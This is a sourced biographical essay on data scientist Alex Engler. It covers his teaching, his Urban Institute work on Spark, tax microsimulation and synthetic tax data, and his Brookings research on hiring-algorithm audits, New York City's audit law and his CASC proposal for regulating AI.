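# Alex Engler: data scientist, Brookings fellow and White House AI policy adviser

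## Education, early jobs and teaching

Alex C. Engler is an American data scientist who has worked mainly on AI governance since 2019. He began as an analyst in government offices and research institutes and taught data science to policy students. He then became a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he wrote about AI regulation. He went from Brookings to the Biden White House, where he worked on AI and technology policy. In May 2025, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, he became executive director of the University of Pennsylvania's Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy.

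The dates up to 2019 in the timeline below come from Engler's resume on the Brookings Institution website. The later entries draw on *Alex Engler*, a biography from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, and on the University of Pennsylvania's *Welcoming Our New Staff*.

| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | B.A. in economics | American University, Washington |
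| 2012 | Intern | Sunlight Foundation, a nonprofit for open government |
| 2013 | Master of Public Policy | Georgetown University, Washington |
| 2013 | Data and research associate | Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress |
| 2013–2014 | Data analyst | The District of Columbia's education office |
| 2014–2017 | Adjunct professor | Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities |
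| 2015 | Online master's degree | Northwestern University, Illinois |
| 2015–2018 | Data scientist | Urban Institute, a think tank for economic and social policy |
| 2017–2019 | Lecturer and program director | University of Chicago |
| 2019 | Consultant for six months | MDRC, a nonprofit that studies social programs |
| From September 2019 | Fellow | Brookings Institution |
| October 2021 – March 2022 | Fellowships in Berlin and Brussels | Hertie School, a university for public policy, and the Center for European Policy Studies, a think tank |
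| Before May 2025 | AI and technology policy posts | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then National Security Council |
| From May 2025 | Executive director | The University of Pennsylvania center |

Georgetown knows first-hand about the 2013 degree and some of the teaching, and confirms them in an alumni profile from its McCourt School of Public Policy, *McCourt Alum Demonstrates What Data Science Can Do for Public Policy*. Most of the other biographies come from organisations that employed Engler or gave him a platform. Such organisations usually print what the speaker sends them, so their agreement with the resume adds little evidence that it is accurate.

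Engler calls his Northwestern degree "data science" on his resume, while the ITIF biography calls it "predictive analytics". Northwestern probably renamed the program after he graduated. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation that gave him a fellowship, says he spent ten years as a data scientist before Brookings. The jobs on his resume run from a 2012 internship to the summer of 2019, so the figure is closer to seven.

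### From policy to programming

Engler studied economics and then public policy before turning to computing. He had already begun teaching graduate students when he finished his technical degree in 2015. In the McCourt School of Public Policy profile, he traces much of his career to the school's statistics courses and a class in data visualization. On *Data Science Mixer*, a podcast from the software company Alteryx, he recalled that some of what he first studied did not excite him much until he found ways to apply it to issues he cared about.

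Engler's first jobs all involved public data. He interned at the Sunlight Foundation in Sunlight Labs, its technical team. Posts at the Congressional Research Service and in the District's education office followed within two years. He gives each a single line on his resume, without duties or projects. The only sign of his output is a report that the Congressional Research Service internally recognized as "of note" in 2013.

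### Teaching at Georgetown, Johns Hopkins and Chicago

In May 2014 Engler became an adjunct, a part-time instructor, at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins. By his own count he taught eleven graduate courses in three years, though he does not say how many at each university. From January 2015 he also worked at the Urban Institute. He developed two of the courses himself, one on data science for public policy and one on interactive graphics for the web. He also taught data visualization, the subject of the class that had impressed him as a student, at first alongside Mark Rom, a Georgetown associate professor. On his resume, he describes his student reviews as "excellent."

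Accounts differ on how much Engler contributed to Georgetown's Master of Science in Data Science for Public Policy, which opened in the fall of 2018. Engler writes that he "proposed, designed, and helped to launch" the degree. Lawfare's contributor biography says he "designed" it, and Stiftung Mercator says he "developed" it. The McCourt School of Public Policy, which runs the degree, says only that he "helped design" it. When The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, covered the announcement in 2017, it quoted the school's dean, the head of the university's analytics program and Paasha Mahdavi, an assistant professor who described how "we've crafted" the curriculum. The article doesn't mention Engler, but that is weak evidence about his role, since he may already have left for Chicago and a reporter would naturally call the faculty who were staying. The school's wording still seems the safest,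 because an adjunct could well have had the idea and drafted the courses, but full-time faculty clearly did some of the work.

From July 2017 to June 2019, Engler directed the University of Chicago's Master of Science in Computational Analysis and Public Policy, a joint degree of the Harris School of Public Policy and the computer science department. UChicago CS's *Ten Years of MSCAPP* credits the program's founding to computer scientist Anne Rogers, Christopher Berry of the Harris School, and others. According to a later advertisement for the same post, Mediabistro's *Program Director*, the director suggests new courses, reads applications, brings in speakers and finds partners who might hire the graduates. Engler says he also hired and supervised instructors in computational economics, civic technology and government data science. He taught large-scale data methods and Data Visualization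 for Policy Analysis, a course that Chicago still offers.

He also claims to have doubled the size of the cohort while "meaningfully improving" the curriculum. The doubling is at least plausible. The degree began with 10 students, according to the University of Chicago's *Ten Years of MSCAPP*, and 57 graduated in the year to June 2021. Since the course takes two years, most of those 57 must have entered in autumn 2019, and the school would have admitted them during Engler's last months as director. Confirming the doubling would require the entering numbers for 2017 and 2018, but the published graduation figures start too late to show them. The program kept growing after he left, reaching 79 graduates in the year to June 2023.

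Engler returned to Georgetown as an adjunct while at Brookings, and the subject he taught changed with his research. His Lawfare biography, from his first years at Brookings, lists it as large-scale data science and visualization. Later biographies, such as *Alex C. Engler*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission posted with his testimony, list it as AI policy.

His part in the Hertie School's Master of Data Science for Public Policy was smaller. According to the ITIF biography, he "will help implement" the new degree during a leave that started in October 2021. The Hertie School (2020) had announced the program eleven months earlier, with a curriculum already divided into public policy, data science and "solution engineering". Its first 38 students had started by early September (Hertie School, 2021). The school later credited Slava Jankin, the founding head of its data science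 laboratory, with much of the work to establish the degree. Engler can therefore have helped only to run its first year, and the biography was written too early to record what he did. That October he also gave a talk with Pegah Maham, which interface's *Data Science for Policy Analysis and Advice* (2021) describes as a discussion of what think tanks in Europe and the United States had learned from data science projects.

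### What these degrees teach

The University of Chicago offers the clearest comparison because one school there runs both a standard policy master's and the computational one. The table compares their current requirements with Georgetown's, which are listed in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Curriculum*. In the table, machine learning means methods by which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones.

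| Required courses | Chicago, standard policy degree | Chicago, computational degree | Georgetown, data science degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the degree | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Politics, economics, management | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Statistics | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and databases | None | 3 | 2 (one may be on very large datasets) |
| Machine learning and modeling | None | 2 | 2 |
| Other | None | Program evaluation | Data visualization; half-courses in ethics and communication |
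| Electives | 12, at least 6 in the policy school | 7, at least 1 in policy and 1 in computing | 2 |

Students in the two Chicago degrees take the same statistics and microeconomics courses. The computational students also take five computer science courses and a compulsory course in program evaluation, which teaches how to tell whether a policy caused the change that followed it. This leaves them fewer electives, which standard students can use to study a field such as health or education in depth. Georgetown students have even less room, with two electives in two years. The first Georgetown data science course, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Syllabus*, runs from basic Python programming through text analysis to work with generative AI models, and also covers software for tracking changes to code.

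These course lists are from 2026, so they don't necessarily show what Engler designed. An early version of Georgetown's degree also had 14 courses and 39 credits, so at least its outline has stayed the same. Chicago is taking the idea further with an 11-month master's in data analytics and policy, which will open in the summer of 2027 and require courses in programming, machine learning and artificial intelligence.

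### The argument for training people in both

Engler made his fullest case for this kind of education in *What all policy analysts need to know about data science*, published by the Brookings Institution in 2020. For about forty years, he argues, most numerical evidence on policy came from randomized experiments, statistical analysis of existing records, and microsimulation models, which apply a policy's rules to each record in a sample of people or households and add up the results. He would keep all three, but argues that new kinds of data have made other methods useful too, and that few policy analysts know them.

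One of his examples comes from Chicago, where the health department used old inspection records to identify factors associated with exposed lead paint, such as a building's age, its last renovation and whether it had stood vacant. The resulting model estimates the risk in homes about to receive a newborn, so inspectors can visit the riskiest first. Cities usually discover exposed lead paint after a child has fallen ill. Engler thinks the approach can be used wherever an agency has an effective service, cannot provide it to everyone, and is unsure where it would do the most good. This requires enough knowledge of the program to recognise a suitable case, as well as the programming and statistics to build the model.

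He cautions that even a dataset of a billion rows may leave people out. Phone records, for example, omit people without phones, and card payments omit people who use cash. An analyst has to know the population well enough to notice who is missing.

Engler also argued that regulators must be able to analyse data to oversee companies, because the evidence of companies' conduct is now in their databases. He wanted agencies to examine hiring software and the models used to decide which patients get extra care. He called for "a core of talented civic data scientists" to carry out algorithm audits, which are structured tests of whether an automated system performs as claimed and treats groups of people fairly. He asked only that officials who would never write code learn enough to interpret the research they receive.

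The need for technical skill in government seems to me the best-supported part of Engler's argument. It is less certain that one person must combine both skills, since an agency could pair an economist with a programmer, an option Engler does not consider in the essay. Schools could also arguably put the effort into basic data training for every policy student instead of training specialists, because managers won't use a specialist's analysis if they can't follow it. Engler would want both, but a school has a limited number of teachers. He ends by recommending joint degrees at Georgetown, Chicago and Pennsylvania, and he had worked on two of those degrees himself.

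### Where the graduates went

If the argument is right, graduates of these programs should go into government. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy publishes the better figures, in its *2022 Career Outcomes Report Highlights* (2023), *MSCAPP Outcomes 2024* and current *MSCAPP Outcomes*.

| Year to June | Graduates | Found work, of those who sought it and reported | Government pay | Nonprofit pay | Private-sector pay |
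|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57 | 46 of 49 (94%) | $82,000 | $85,000 | $104,000 |
| 2023 | 79 | 71 of 74 (96%) | $80,000 | $92,000 | $131,500 |
| 2025 | 66 | 44 of 51 (86%) | $86,000 | $87,000 | $132,500 |

The 2021 salaries are medians, while the later ones are listed as averages, and they come from small groups, with only 23 people in 2025. Even so, private jobs paid much more than government jobs, by over $45,000 in the two later years. That gives graduates a strong reason not to take the kind of work Engler wanted to train people for. In the class of 2021, the closest to his time as director, no sector, including government, hired more than 45 percent of the graduates who reported a job.

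Georgetown's degree is smaller, with an average cohort of "21+". The McCourt School of Public Policy's *Master of Science in Data Science for Public Policy* lists a median salary of $103,200 for recent graduates, along with that cohort size. Its graduates' employers include Congress, the World Bank, Google and Procter & Gamble, but the school does not give the share of graduates at each. The school's *Employment Outcomes* puts 43 percent of 2024 graduates in the public sector, but that figure covers the whole school, and most of its students take other degrees.

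High employment among these graduates shows that employers want them, but not that agencies make better decisions because of them. Neither university reports how many graduates audit algorithms. The closest example in Chicago's publicity is a 2024 graduate at a university laboratory who writes code to check whether 350,000 public water systems comply with the rules.

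## Data science at the Urban Institute

In his resume, posted by the Brookings Institution, Engler calls himself the Urban Institute's first data scientist and says he founded its user groups for the programming languages R and Python. He also claims "a critical role" in turning the IT department into a Center for Technology and Data Science. After moving to Chicago, he stayed involved in Urban's work until December 2018, by his account. Most of the work he lists from the job was on three projects. One let researchers rent powerful computers by the hour, another moved a tax model onto rented computers, and the third set out to replace confidential tax returns with artificial ones.

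### Spark for Social Science

In *Spark for Social Science*, a slide talk from his time at Chicago, Engler described data of about one billion rows and a couple of hundred columns, or roughly one terabyte. He expected it to grow to tens of billions of rows. Programs such as R and Stata normally load a whole dataset into working memory, and a terabyte is many times what an ordinary desktop's memory can hold. Urban could not afford a permanent cluster of computers working together.

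The team chose Apache Spark, open-source software that splits a large dataset by row across many computers, which analyse their parts at the same time. To find an average income, each computer adds up and counts the incomes in its own rows, and Spark combines the totals. A regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once, takes repeated rounds. In each round, every computer works out from its own rows how the current estimates should change, and Spark combines these corrections to produce the estimates for the next round.

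Spark also records the steps that produced each partition. If a machine fails, Spark can repeat those steps to rebuild the lost partitions, which uses less memory than keeping a second copy of everything there.

Partitioning helps much less when an analysis has to rearrange the table, because the machines must send rows to one another over the network. Spark also lacked some methods that social scientists use. It couldn't yet do quantile regression, which can estimate effects on the median or the poorest tenth instead of the average. However, it could fit the models behind difference-in-differences, a common way to estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes in two groups.

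*Spark for Social Science* (MacDonald, Engler and colleagues, 2018), a conference abstract with the same title as the talk, reports that two scripts spared researchers most of the setup. One script rents a cluster from Amazon's cloud service. The other installs the statistical software, so that a researcher can open a web browser and start writing R or Python. The cluster is ready in 10 to 12 minutes. According to the Urban Institute's manual, the data stay in Amazon's permanent storage, and Spark loads them into the cluster when they are needed for an analysis.

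In Engler's example, a researcher rents four machines with 244 gigabytes of memory each, about a terabyte in total, for around $10 an hour. Leaving them on all year would cost nearly $88,000, so most of the saving comes from switching them off. Researchers still had to learn a new language, since most at Urban preferred the commercial packages SAS and Stata. The team published tutorials, and Engler planned a course.

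According to his resume, the project won Urban's President's Award for technology innovation in 2016, and "DYNASIM: Visualizing Older Americans' Future Well-Being" won it in 2017. Both awards came from his employer, so they show that Urban valued the work but not how many researchers used it.

### The tax model in the cloud

Engler's slides listed "microsimulation in the cloud" among the uses of rented computers. The model belonged to the Tax Policy Center, a joint venture of Urban and Brookings. It holds a sample of roughly 150,000 tax returns, plus records for people who do not file, all weighted to represent the whole country. It compares the tax due under current law with the tax due under a proposal. A settings file holds hundreds of tax rules, so an analyst can test a larger standard deduction by changing a few numbers. But on a desktop, analysts edited these files by hand and ran the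 simulations one after another.

*Scaling Microsimulation Modeling in the Cloud* (Kelly, Ueyama and Harris, 2019) illustrates the problem with an analyst who wants to compare 100 versions of a tax credit. If each run takes 10 minutes, doing them one after another takes 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours. If a faster machine cuts each run to 5 minutes and ten run at once, the job takes 50 minutes. With all 100 running at once, it would take 5 minutes.

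The team left most of the model's old code alone. It packaged the model with all the software it needs, so that identical copies could run on any machine, and wrote a program to produce the settings files. For example, an analyst can have the program raise the standard deduction in $100 steps, saving a new file for each. The system then rents the machines, distributes the runs, and gathers the results in one table that links each result to its settings.

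Kelly and colleagues report that this made the work at least 65 times faster, at under $0.02 a run. They compare about 4 hours in the cloud with an estimated 260 hours for 2,500 runs on a desktop. The desktop total includes 208 hours for a person to edit settings files, at 5 minutes each, and 52 hours for the simulations. Automating the editing saved more time than the extra computing power did. The desktop total is based on assumptions rather than measured, but it favors the desktop by allowing no time for mistakes in the 2,500 files.

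The center used the system to study the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in December 2017, seven weeks after the bill was introduced. *The TCJA* (McClelland, Berger and colleagues, 2019) varies eight features of the individual income tax, including the tax rates, the standard deduction and the limit on deducting state and local taxes. Each feature has between two and four possible values, which combine to make 9,216 plans, including the law itself. At the guide's rate of 2,500 runs a day, running them all would take less than four days.

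They found that 61 percent of the plans cost less than the law. About 48 percent cost less and also raised average after-tax income in every fifth of the income distribution, compared with the rules before 2017. One of these plans raised it by at least 1 percent in each fifth and cost about $70 billion less than the law in 2018. They estimated that the law itself raised average after-tax income by only 0.4 percent in the bottom fifth and 3 percent in the top fifth.

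The percentages depend on the values the researchers chose, so they don't mean that 61 percent of all possible tax laws would have been cheaper. The study is more informative about who gains. Over 30 percent of the plans cost less than the law and gave the bottom fifth more, while fewer than 1 percent cost less and gave the top fifth more, so Congress had few cheaper ways among these options to help the highest earners as much.

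### Who led the grants

Engler's resume lists him as principal investigator, or project leader, on grants of $616,926 and $263,000. Both amounts match Alfred P. Sloan Foundation awards to Urban, for which the foundation names other investigators.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (2017) names Robert McClelland of the Tax Policy Center for the larger award, which was to move the tax model to the cloud. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation (2016) names Alanna McCargo for the smaller one. She led the project with Laurie Goodman at Urban's Housing Finance Policy Center. They planned to link mortgage records with census data and let researchers analyse the result through Spark for Social Science. Engler describes this grant as funding for large-scale data systems, with housing finance data as a test case.

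Engler is also not listed as an author of the two 2019 reports on the tax model or thanked in their acknowledgments. He had moved to Chicago in the year of the larger grant but still had a role at Urban.

### Synthetic tax data

Engler's part in the third project is easier to confirm because he is the second of eight authors on its founding paper, *Safely Expanding Research Access to Administrative Tax Data*. Burman, Engler and colleagues presented their plan at a conference in June 2018. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation helped fund the work, and Engler says on his resume that he was the project's statistical and programming lead.

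The plan addressed a problem with the sample of tax returns that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) releases to researchers. The file for 2012 had 172,411 records, representing 144.6 million returns. Removing names isn't enough to protect the people in it, because anyone can look up many public employees' salaries and most property tax bills, then search the file for a record with matching figures. A match would reveal the rest of that person's return. The IRS therefore also removes the state of residence, caps the number of dependents, rounds every amount and replaces some values with group averages. As more personal information appears online, the agency has to distort the file further, which makes it less useful for research.

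Burman and colleagues proposed to replace it with synthetic data, artificial records drawn from a statistical model of real ones. They explain the aim with a thought experiment in which a random sample of taxpayers vanishes, as if they had never existed, leaving only their tax returns. The returns would represent the population as well as any other random sample, and publishing them would violate no one's privacy. The practical question is how closely a statistical model can approximate such returns.

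Their main method, sequential regression, builds each return one item at a time. It relies on the fact that the probability of a whole return, with items Y1 to Yk, is a product of simpler probabilities:

f(Y1, Y2, …, Yk) = f1(Y1) × f2(Y2 | Y1) × … × fk(Yk | Y1, …, Yk−1)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose wages come first and interest second. The program draws a wage, say $50,000, from a smoothed version of the real distribution. It then predicts the interest for someone with that wage, using a regression fitted to real returns, and adds a random error so that people with the same wage do not all get the same interest. It generates each later item in the same way, using all the items before it. The program calculates totals such as taxable income from the finished items, as a taxpayer would.

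For items with few possible values, such as counts, the team preferred classification and regression trees. A tree splits the real returns repeatedly, perhaps by marital status and then by income, until each branch holds similar returns. The program finds the branch that matches the artificial return and draws a value from the real returns in it. Trees can pick up irregular patterns that no one specified in a regression, but they need more computing. The team planned to run much of the work on Spark.

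The richest taxpayers are the hardest to handle because they pay a large share of all income tax, so the file must represent them well, but they are also the easiest to identify. The proposed method would preserve only the average and the spread of the most extreme values.

A synthetic file can reproduce only the patterns that its model captures. Burman and colleagues give an example from survey data on married couples, in which the number of couples drops abruptly at the point where the wife starts to earn more than the husband. The drop disappears in a synthetic version because the model smooths it away. Tax law creates many such jumps, for instance where a credit ends at a certain income. Economists often study these jumps to learn how people respond to taxes, so a synthetic file could mislead them on some of the questions they care about most.

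The plan therefore also included a validation server, which runs a researcher's program on confidential data and returns only results checked for privacy. The researcher would write and test the program on the synthetic file, which has the same structure as the real one, then send it to the IRS to run.

Even results without names can leak information if there are enough of them. A system might add random noise to each answer, but someone who asked the same question many times could average the noise away. The authors therefore suggested a "privacy budget" that each request would partly use up. They also wanted to charge fees that rise with the amount of data a request uses. Engler later made a related case for giving researchers access to online platforms' data.

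### What later teams built

The project began, as the 2018 paper had proposed, with people whose incomes are too low to require a tax return. *A Synthetic Supplemental Public-Use File of Low-Income Information Return Data* (Bowen, Bryant and colleagues, 2020) described the method and tested the results. Engler is not among the report's ten authors, nor on the project team of 24 listed in *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System* (Burman, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). By 2024 the team was still building returns item by item, but now mainly with decision trees. By the team's own assessment, its synthetic file of full tax returns was comparable to the traditional file and better in some ways. The team planned to have outside users test a file for 2015 before releasing one for 2016.

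Urban also built two prototypes of the validation server, and the second was working by early 2024. Mendonca, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype*, explain that the server adds noise automatically, so staff don't have to check each result by hand. Researchers have one privacy budget for refining an analysis and another for publishing it. Error messages remain a problem because programmers need them to fix mistakes, but they can reveal confidential values. For user testing, the prototype ran on public data instead of real tax records.

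The public release has taken longer than the team hoped. In January 2026, O'Hara, Straus and colleagues reported in *A Secure Query System to Improve Access to Individual Income Tax Data* that the team had produced the low-income files for 2012 to 2015, while users were still testing the 2015 file of full returns. According to USAFacts' *Improving the Timeliness, Accessibility, and Usefulness of Tax Data* (2026), outdated technology at the IRS hinders both the synthetic files and the server.

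The IRS says in an undated notice on its *SOI Tax Stats* page that it has withdrawn the traditional files for 2012 to 2015 and will offer a synthetic one "in the next few months". The agency's *SOI Tax Stats Upcoming Data Releases* for April to June 2026 did not include the synthetic file, and neither does its schedule for October to December, though both are tentative. No traditional file covers any year after 2015, so economists outside government still had no public file of returns filed under the 2017 individual tax cuts when Congress extended them in 2025.

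## AI policy research at Brookings and in Europe

According to his resume, Engler's Brookings fellowship began in September 2019. In an event transcript from April 2021, Brookings (2021) introduces him as its David Rubenstein fellow in Governance Studies. He was still a fellow in September 2023, when Heilweil (2023) interviewed him for FedScoop's *A new idea for AI regulation*. His Brookings profile lists him, without dates, as a former fellow of its Center for Technology Innovation.

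Two awards supported his six-month leave in Europe: a Fulbright-Schuman Innovation Award, from a US and EU exchange program, and a senior fellowship from Stiftung Mercator. After his time at the Hertie School, he was to study AI regulation at the Center for European Policy Studies, where he remained an associate fellow. Stiftung Mercator lists his topics as how German, EU and international AI rules fit together, German data science for social good, and Europe's role in debates about military AI. ITIF says he would "study" EU regulation, which fits a visiting researcher better than the EEOC biography's statement that he "worked on the EU AI Act" during this time. The biography's wording could suggest that he helped draft the law. He also ran a forum with Joshua Meltzer and Cameron Kerry on AI cooperation between the United States, the EU and five other governments.

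His subjects became broader over these four years. In 2021 he wrote about individual uses of algorithms, such as hiring and awarding college scholarships. By 2022 he was analysing the EU AI Act, which covers many uses and sets duties mainly by the risk of each. In 2023 he proposed his own regulatory system for the United States.

### What a hiring audit should examine

Employers can buy software for almost every stage of hiring, including tools that place job advertisements, rank resumes, and score games or recorded interviews. Most of these tools learn from past candidates or employees to predict how well an applicant would do the job. In *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which Brookings published in March 2021, Engler cites a review of 28 studies that found no change over 25 years in hiring discrimination against African Americans. He thinks a carefully built algorithm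 could be fairer than human recruiters, but he doubts that vendors will take that care, because testing for fairness costs money and employers can't easily tell which vendors' claims of "unbiased models" are true.

An algorithm audit could check those claims, but only if it covers the right things. Engler compares two such audits. The vendor HireVue hired a consulting firm, ORCAA, which read the documentation for one of its assessments and talked to staff and outsiders about improvements. ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the result in a press release, according to Engler, and required anyone who wanted to read the audit to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers at Northeastern University examined seven models from another vendor, Pymetrics, some of them chosen at random. They had the data and source code, stress-tested the code with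 artificial cases, and were paid before they delivered their results, but they did not publish bias statistics for the finished models.

Engler's criteria for an audit start with the auditor's independence and access to data, code or trained models. Because a vendor may build hundreds of models a year, he wants auditors to examine a representative sample. He advises them not to assume that the company is acting in good faith, and to ask what the model predicts. For example, if managers give some salespeople better leads, a model's sales predictions will reflect that favoritism as well as the salespeople's skill.

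The most familiar fairness test compares how often a hiring tool selects people from different groups. Engler would keep it but add others, because equal selection rates can hide unfairness. A tool might select men and women equally often and still give low scores to women who turned out to be excellent employees. He would compare scores among people who succeeded in the job, examine combinations such as race and gender, and consider people with disabilities, whose records may be unlike anything in the training data.

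He also expects auditors to be lenient with the companies that pay them. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but investors, professional standards, lawsuits and regulators restrain them. (Engler credits the auditing standards to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which actually writes the rules for companies' accounts, but this error doesn't undermine the comparison.) Algorithm auditors faced almost none of these pressures in 2021. Engler therefore wanted a firm definition of an audit, backed by government inspections and legal liability.

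Among other changes, Engler sought to revise the federal guidelines on hiring tests. Under them, a vendor whose tool disadvantages a group can defend it by showing that it predicts job performance. He calls this defense unreasonable for machine learning because such models are built to predict. A model can predict managers' ratings accurately because it has learned the managers' prejudices.

He made these arguments at a January 31, 2023 hearing of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. At the same hearing, Venkatasubramanian (2023) similarly warned in *Testimony of Suresh Venkatasubramanian* that hype had obscured documented problems with such tools. In *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, Engler urged the commission to look beyond hiring to pay, promotion and dismissal. He wanted it to hire data scientists and auditors, and to buy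 and test employment software even before it had a case to bring, as a federal laboratory already did with face recognition.

Engler told the commission that algorithms make or significantly contribute to most employment decisions at medium and large businesses, though he conceded in the same paragraph that the survey evidence is hard to interpret. The testimony is good evidence of his views but weaker evidence that he changed anything, because the commission's draft enforcement plan already listed technology-related discrimination before he spoke. He praised the plan for including it.

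### New York City tries it

New York City has since come close to testing Engler's argument. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit reports an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though the city's law sets no minimum.

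For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. About 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and all of those ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

The larger problem was missing information. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the calculations left them out. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would fall to 40 out of 120, and their ratio to 0.67. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation on the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case, which puts every unknown applicant in one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants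 resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

Some audits could hardly have detected bias. The law allows invented "test data" when real records are too few, and some auditors used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats people. The law also lets employers pool their records, so a company can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. Engler had warned in 2021 that choices like these determine whether an audit brings accountability or is "theater for public relations."

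Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, which covered the law's first two years. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the agency.

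This supports Engler's view that narrow audits mislead and that audits need a working regulator behind them. It can't show that his fuller audit would succeed, since the city never asked for one. New York also exposed a problem he had not dwelt on in 2021. Its law applies only where the software replaces human judgment or outweighs other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found only 13 different audit reports, but could not tell how many of the employers that published none were breaking the law.

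Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect a more aggressive agency with more money and staff. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Engler thought audits might not suit job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed, and suggested opening their data to independent researchers. ITIF describes him as "especially concerned" with how little the public knows about the effects of digital platforms. Outsiders cannot measure those effects without the companies' records, a problem similar to the one Urban's synthetic tax data was meant to address.

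### The Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification

In 2023 Engler proposed a general approach to regulating AI in the United States, the Critical Algorithmic Systems Classification, or CASC. He set it out in a Brookings report, *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, and more bluntly in a short version, *Proposing the CASC* (2023). Under CASC, Congress would give a list of federal agencies new powers to demand information about algorithms that matter in their fields and to write binding rules for the most important ones.

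CASC's definition of an algorithm is deliberately broad, covering any computation whose result serves as a basis for a decision, from a forty-year-old decision tree to generative AI. An agency would regulate a category of systems that do the same job, such as ranking resumes, whoever makes them. CASC would exclude free and open-source software, and government systems not bought from companies. To regulate a category, the agency would have to show that the category passes three tests.

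| Test | What the agency must show | Hiring software | College scholarship software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Possible harm to health care access, equal opportunity or access to essential services | Access to jobs | Access to education |
| Reach | Effects on a set number of US residents, perhaps 500,000, or on over 25% of a particular group | Probably passes: tens of millions affected | Probably passes: hundreds of colleges use it |
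| Authority | The agency already regulates the process | Passes: the EEOC enforces job discrimination law | Doubtful |

Engler's usual example is hiring. The EEOC would first identify a category of software, such as resume-ranking tools, and gather what it could about its use. It would then send administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without first suing, to employers and their software vendors. The EEOC could obtain data, code, trained models and documents, and interview the people who built and used the system. It would have to protect private data and trade secrets.

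If the software passed the tests, the EEOC would propose a rule and take public comments. (The report first called this "formal" rulemaking, a term with a specific legal meaning Engler did not intend, and Brookings later removed the word.) The rule might require vendors to measure accuracy before selling a product, meet a non-discrimination standard, and keep their models for inspection. It might give applicants the right to know that software is being used to assess them, get an explanation, correct their data, or ask for a human alternative. The agency could choose only the requirements that address the risks it had found. Afterwards it would keep using subpoenas to check compliance, and could seek court orders, repayment for victims and civil penalties.

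This would fill a gap left by the New York law. The regulator would decide which systems are covered, and it could inspect the model itself instead of relying on the employer's summary. It could also regulate vendors. Engler says the EEOC cannot directly enforce discrimination law against a company that develops and sells a biased tool, so it has to pursue employers one at a time.

CASC is harder to apply to college scholarships. In *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* (2021), Engler describes software that predicts how likely each student is to enroll, then helps the college decide how much aid would persuade more of them to come. This lets colleges vary the price with what students seem willing to pay. Engler suggests that the Department of Education could regulate these systems under CASC, but he also lists them among the algorithms that nobody currently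 supervises. An agency can use CASC only where it already has authority over the process, so the department would have to argue that its existing powers cover how colleges set prices. Colleges would surely contest that in court. CASC would therefore either expand federal regulation, which Engler says he does not intend, or leave out one of his own examples.

### A single AI agency, or better laws

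Engler prefers CASC to a new AI agency because human and automated decisions are hard to separate. If a recruiter reads the ten resumes that a program ranks highest, both the program and the recruiter shape the result. With a separate AI agency, two regulators would oversee one hiring decision, each with its own rules. The AI agency's workload would also grow as software spread, while the agencies with expertise in employment, housing and credit would shrink.

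Engler is convincing about the overlap but less convincing about staffing. His draft list names sixteen agencies and departments, and most would need engineers who can analyze a commercial model in detail, while a central agency could hire one strong team. He accepts that agencies lack these skills, and his suggested remedies include shared technical resources, which would recreate part of a central regulator. He also told FedScoop that a central body might still be useful for things CASC does not cover, such as governing online platforms or large AI models themselves.

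Engler objects to having agencies rely on existing laws instead, because Congress wrote many of them decades ago for human decision-makers. For example, vendors of algorithmic credit scores fall outside the main law against discrimination in lending. He thinks the best answer would be to update every civil rights and consumer protection law, and he admits in the short version that most of the experts he consulted also preferred this to CASC. He rejects it on political grounds, because the work would be enormous and reopening civil rights laws might lead Congress to weaken them. Illinois has shown that a state can update its own civil rights law. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment and required notice of its use.

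CASC's worst weakness is that it is slow. Engler cites a government study of sixteen cases in which making a rule took four years on average, and a rule can come only after an algorithm already affects many people. A presidential election will usually fall within that time, and a new administration can drop the work. He suggests adding a few rights that would immediately apply to every algorithm, including disclosure and non-discrimination, and letting individuals sue to enforce them. That would protect people sooner, but it would make CASC a much more ambitious proposal. Engler predicted that "some offices" in Congress would consider the proposal seriously.

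### Would the world copy the EU?

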